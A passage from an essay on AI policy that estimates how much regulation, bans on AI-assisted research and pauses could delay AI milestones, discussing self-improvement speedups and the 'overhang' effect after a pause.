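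If that is right, most laws would come too late. A rule that slows research by 30 percent delays a milestone ten years away by more than four years, but delays one a year away by only about five months. Past delays of many years, such as those to American reactors or Golden Rice, would then be a poor guide to how many months regulation might delay AI.

But self-improvement also gives regulators more to restrict. If AI is making research 1.7 times as fast, a complete ban on using it for research would cut the pace by about 41 percent. In the worked example, six doublings would then take almost 37 months instead of 21.6, assuming the time horizon depends on the pace of research in the same way. Companies would have a strong incentive to evade the ban, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether an AI system was writing ordinary software or helping to design its successor.

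Even a pause that everyone obeyed might delay AI by less than its full length. Carlsmith warns of "overhangs", in which chips and ideas accumulate during a slowdown and companies use them all at once afterwards. Something similar happened with gene splicing, where chemists and biologists developed faster methods while the riskiest experiments were on hold. If AI companies recovered half the lost progress soon after a one-year pause, the pause would delay later milestones by only six months.
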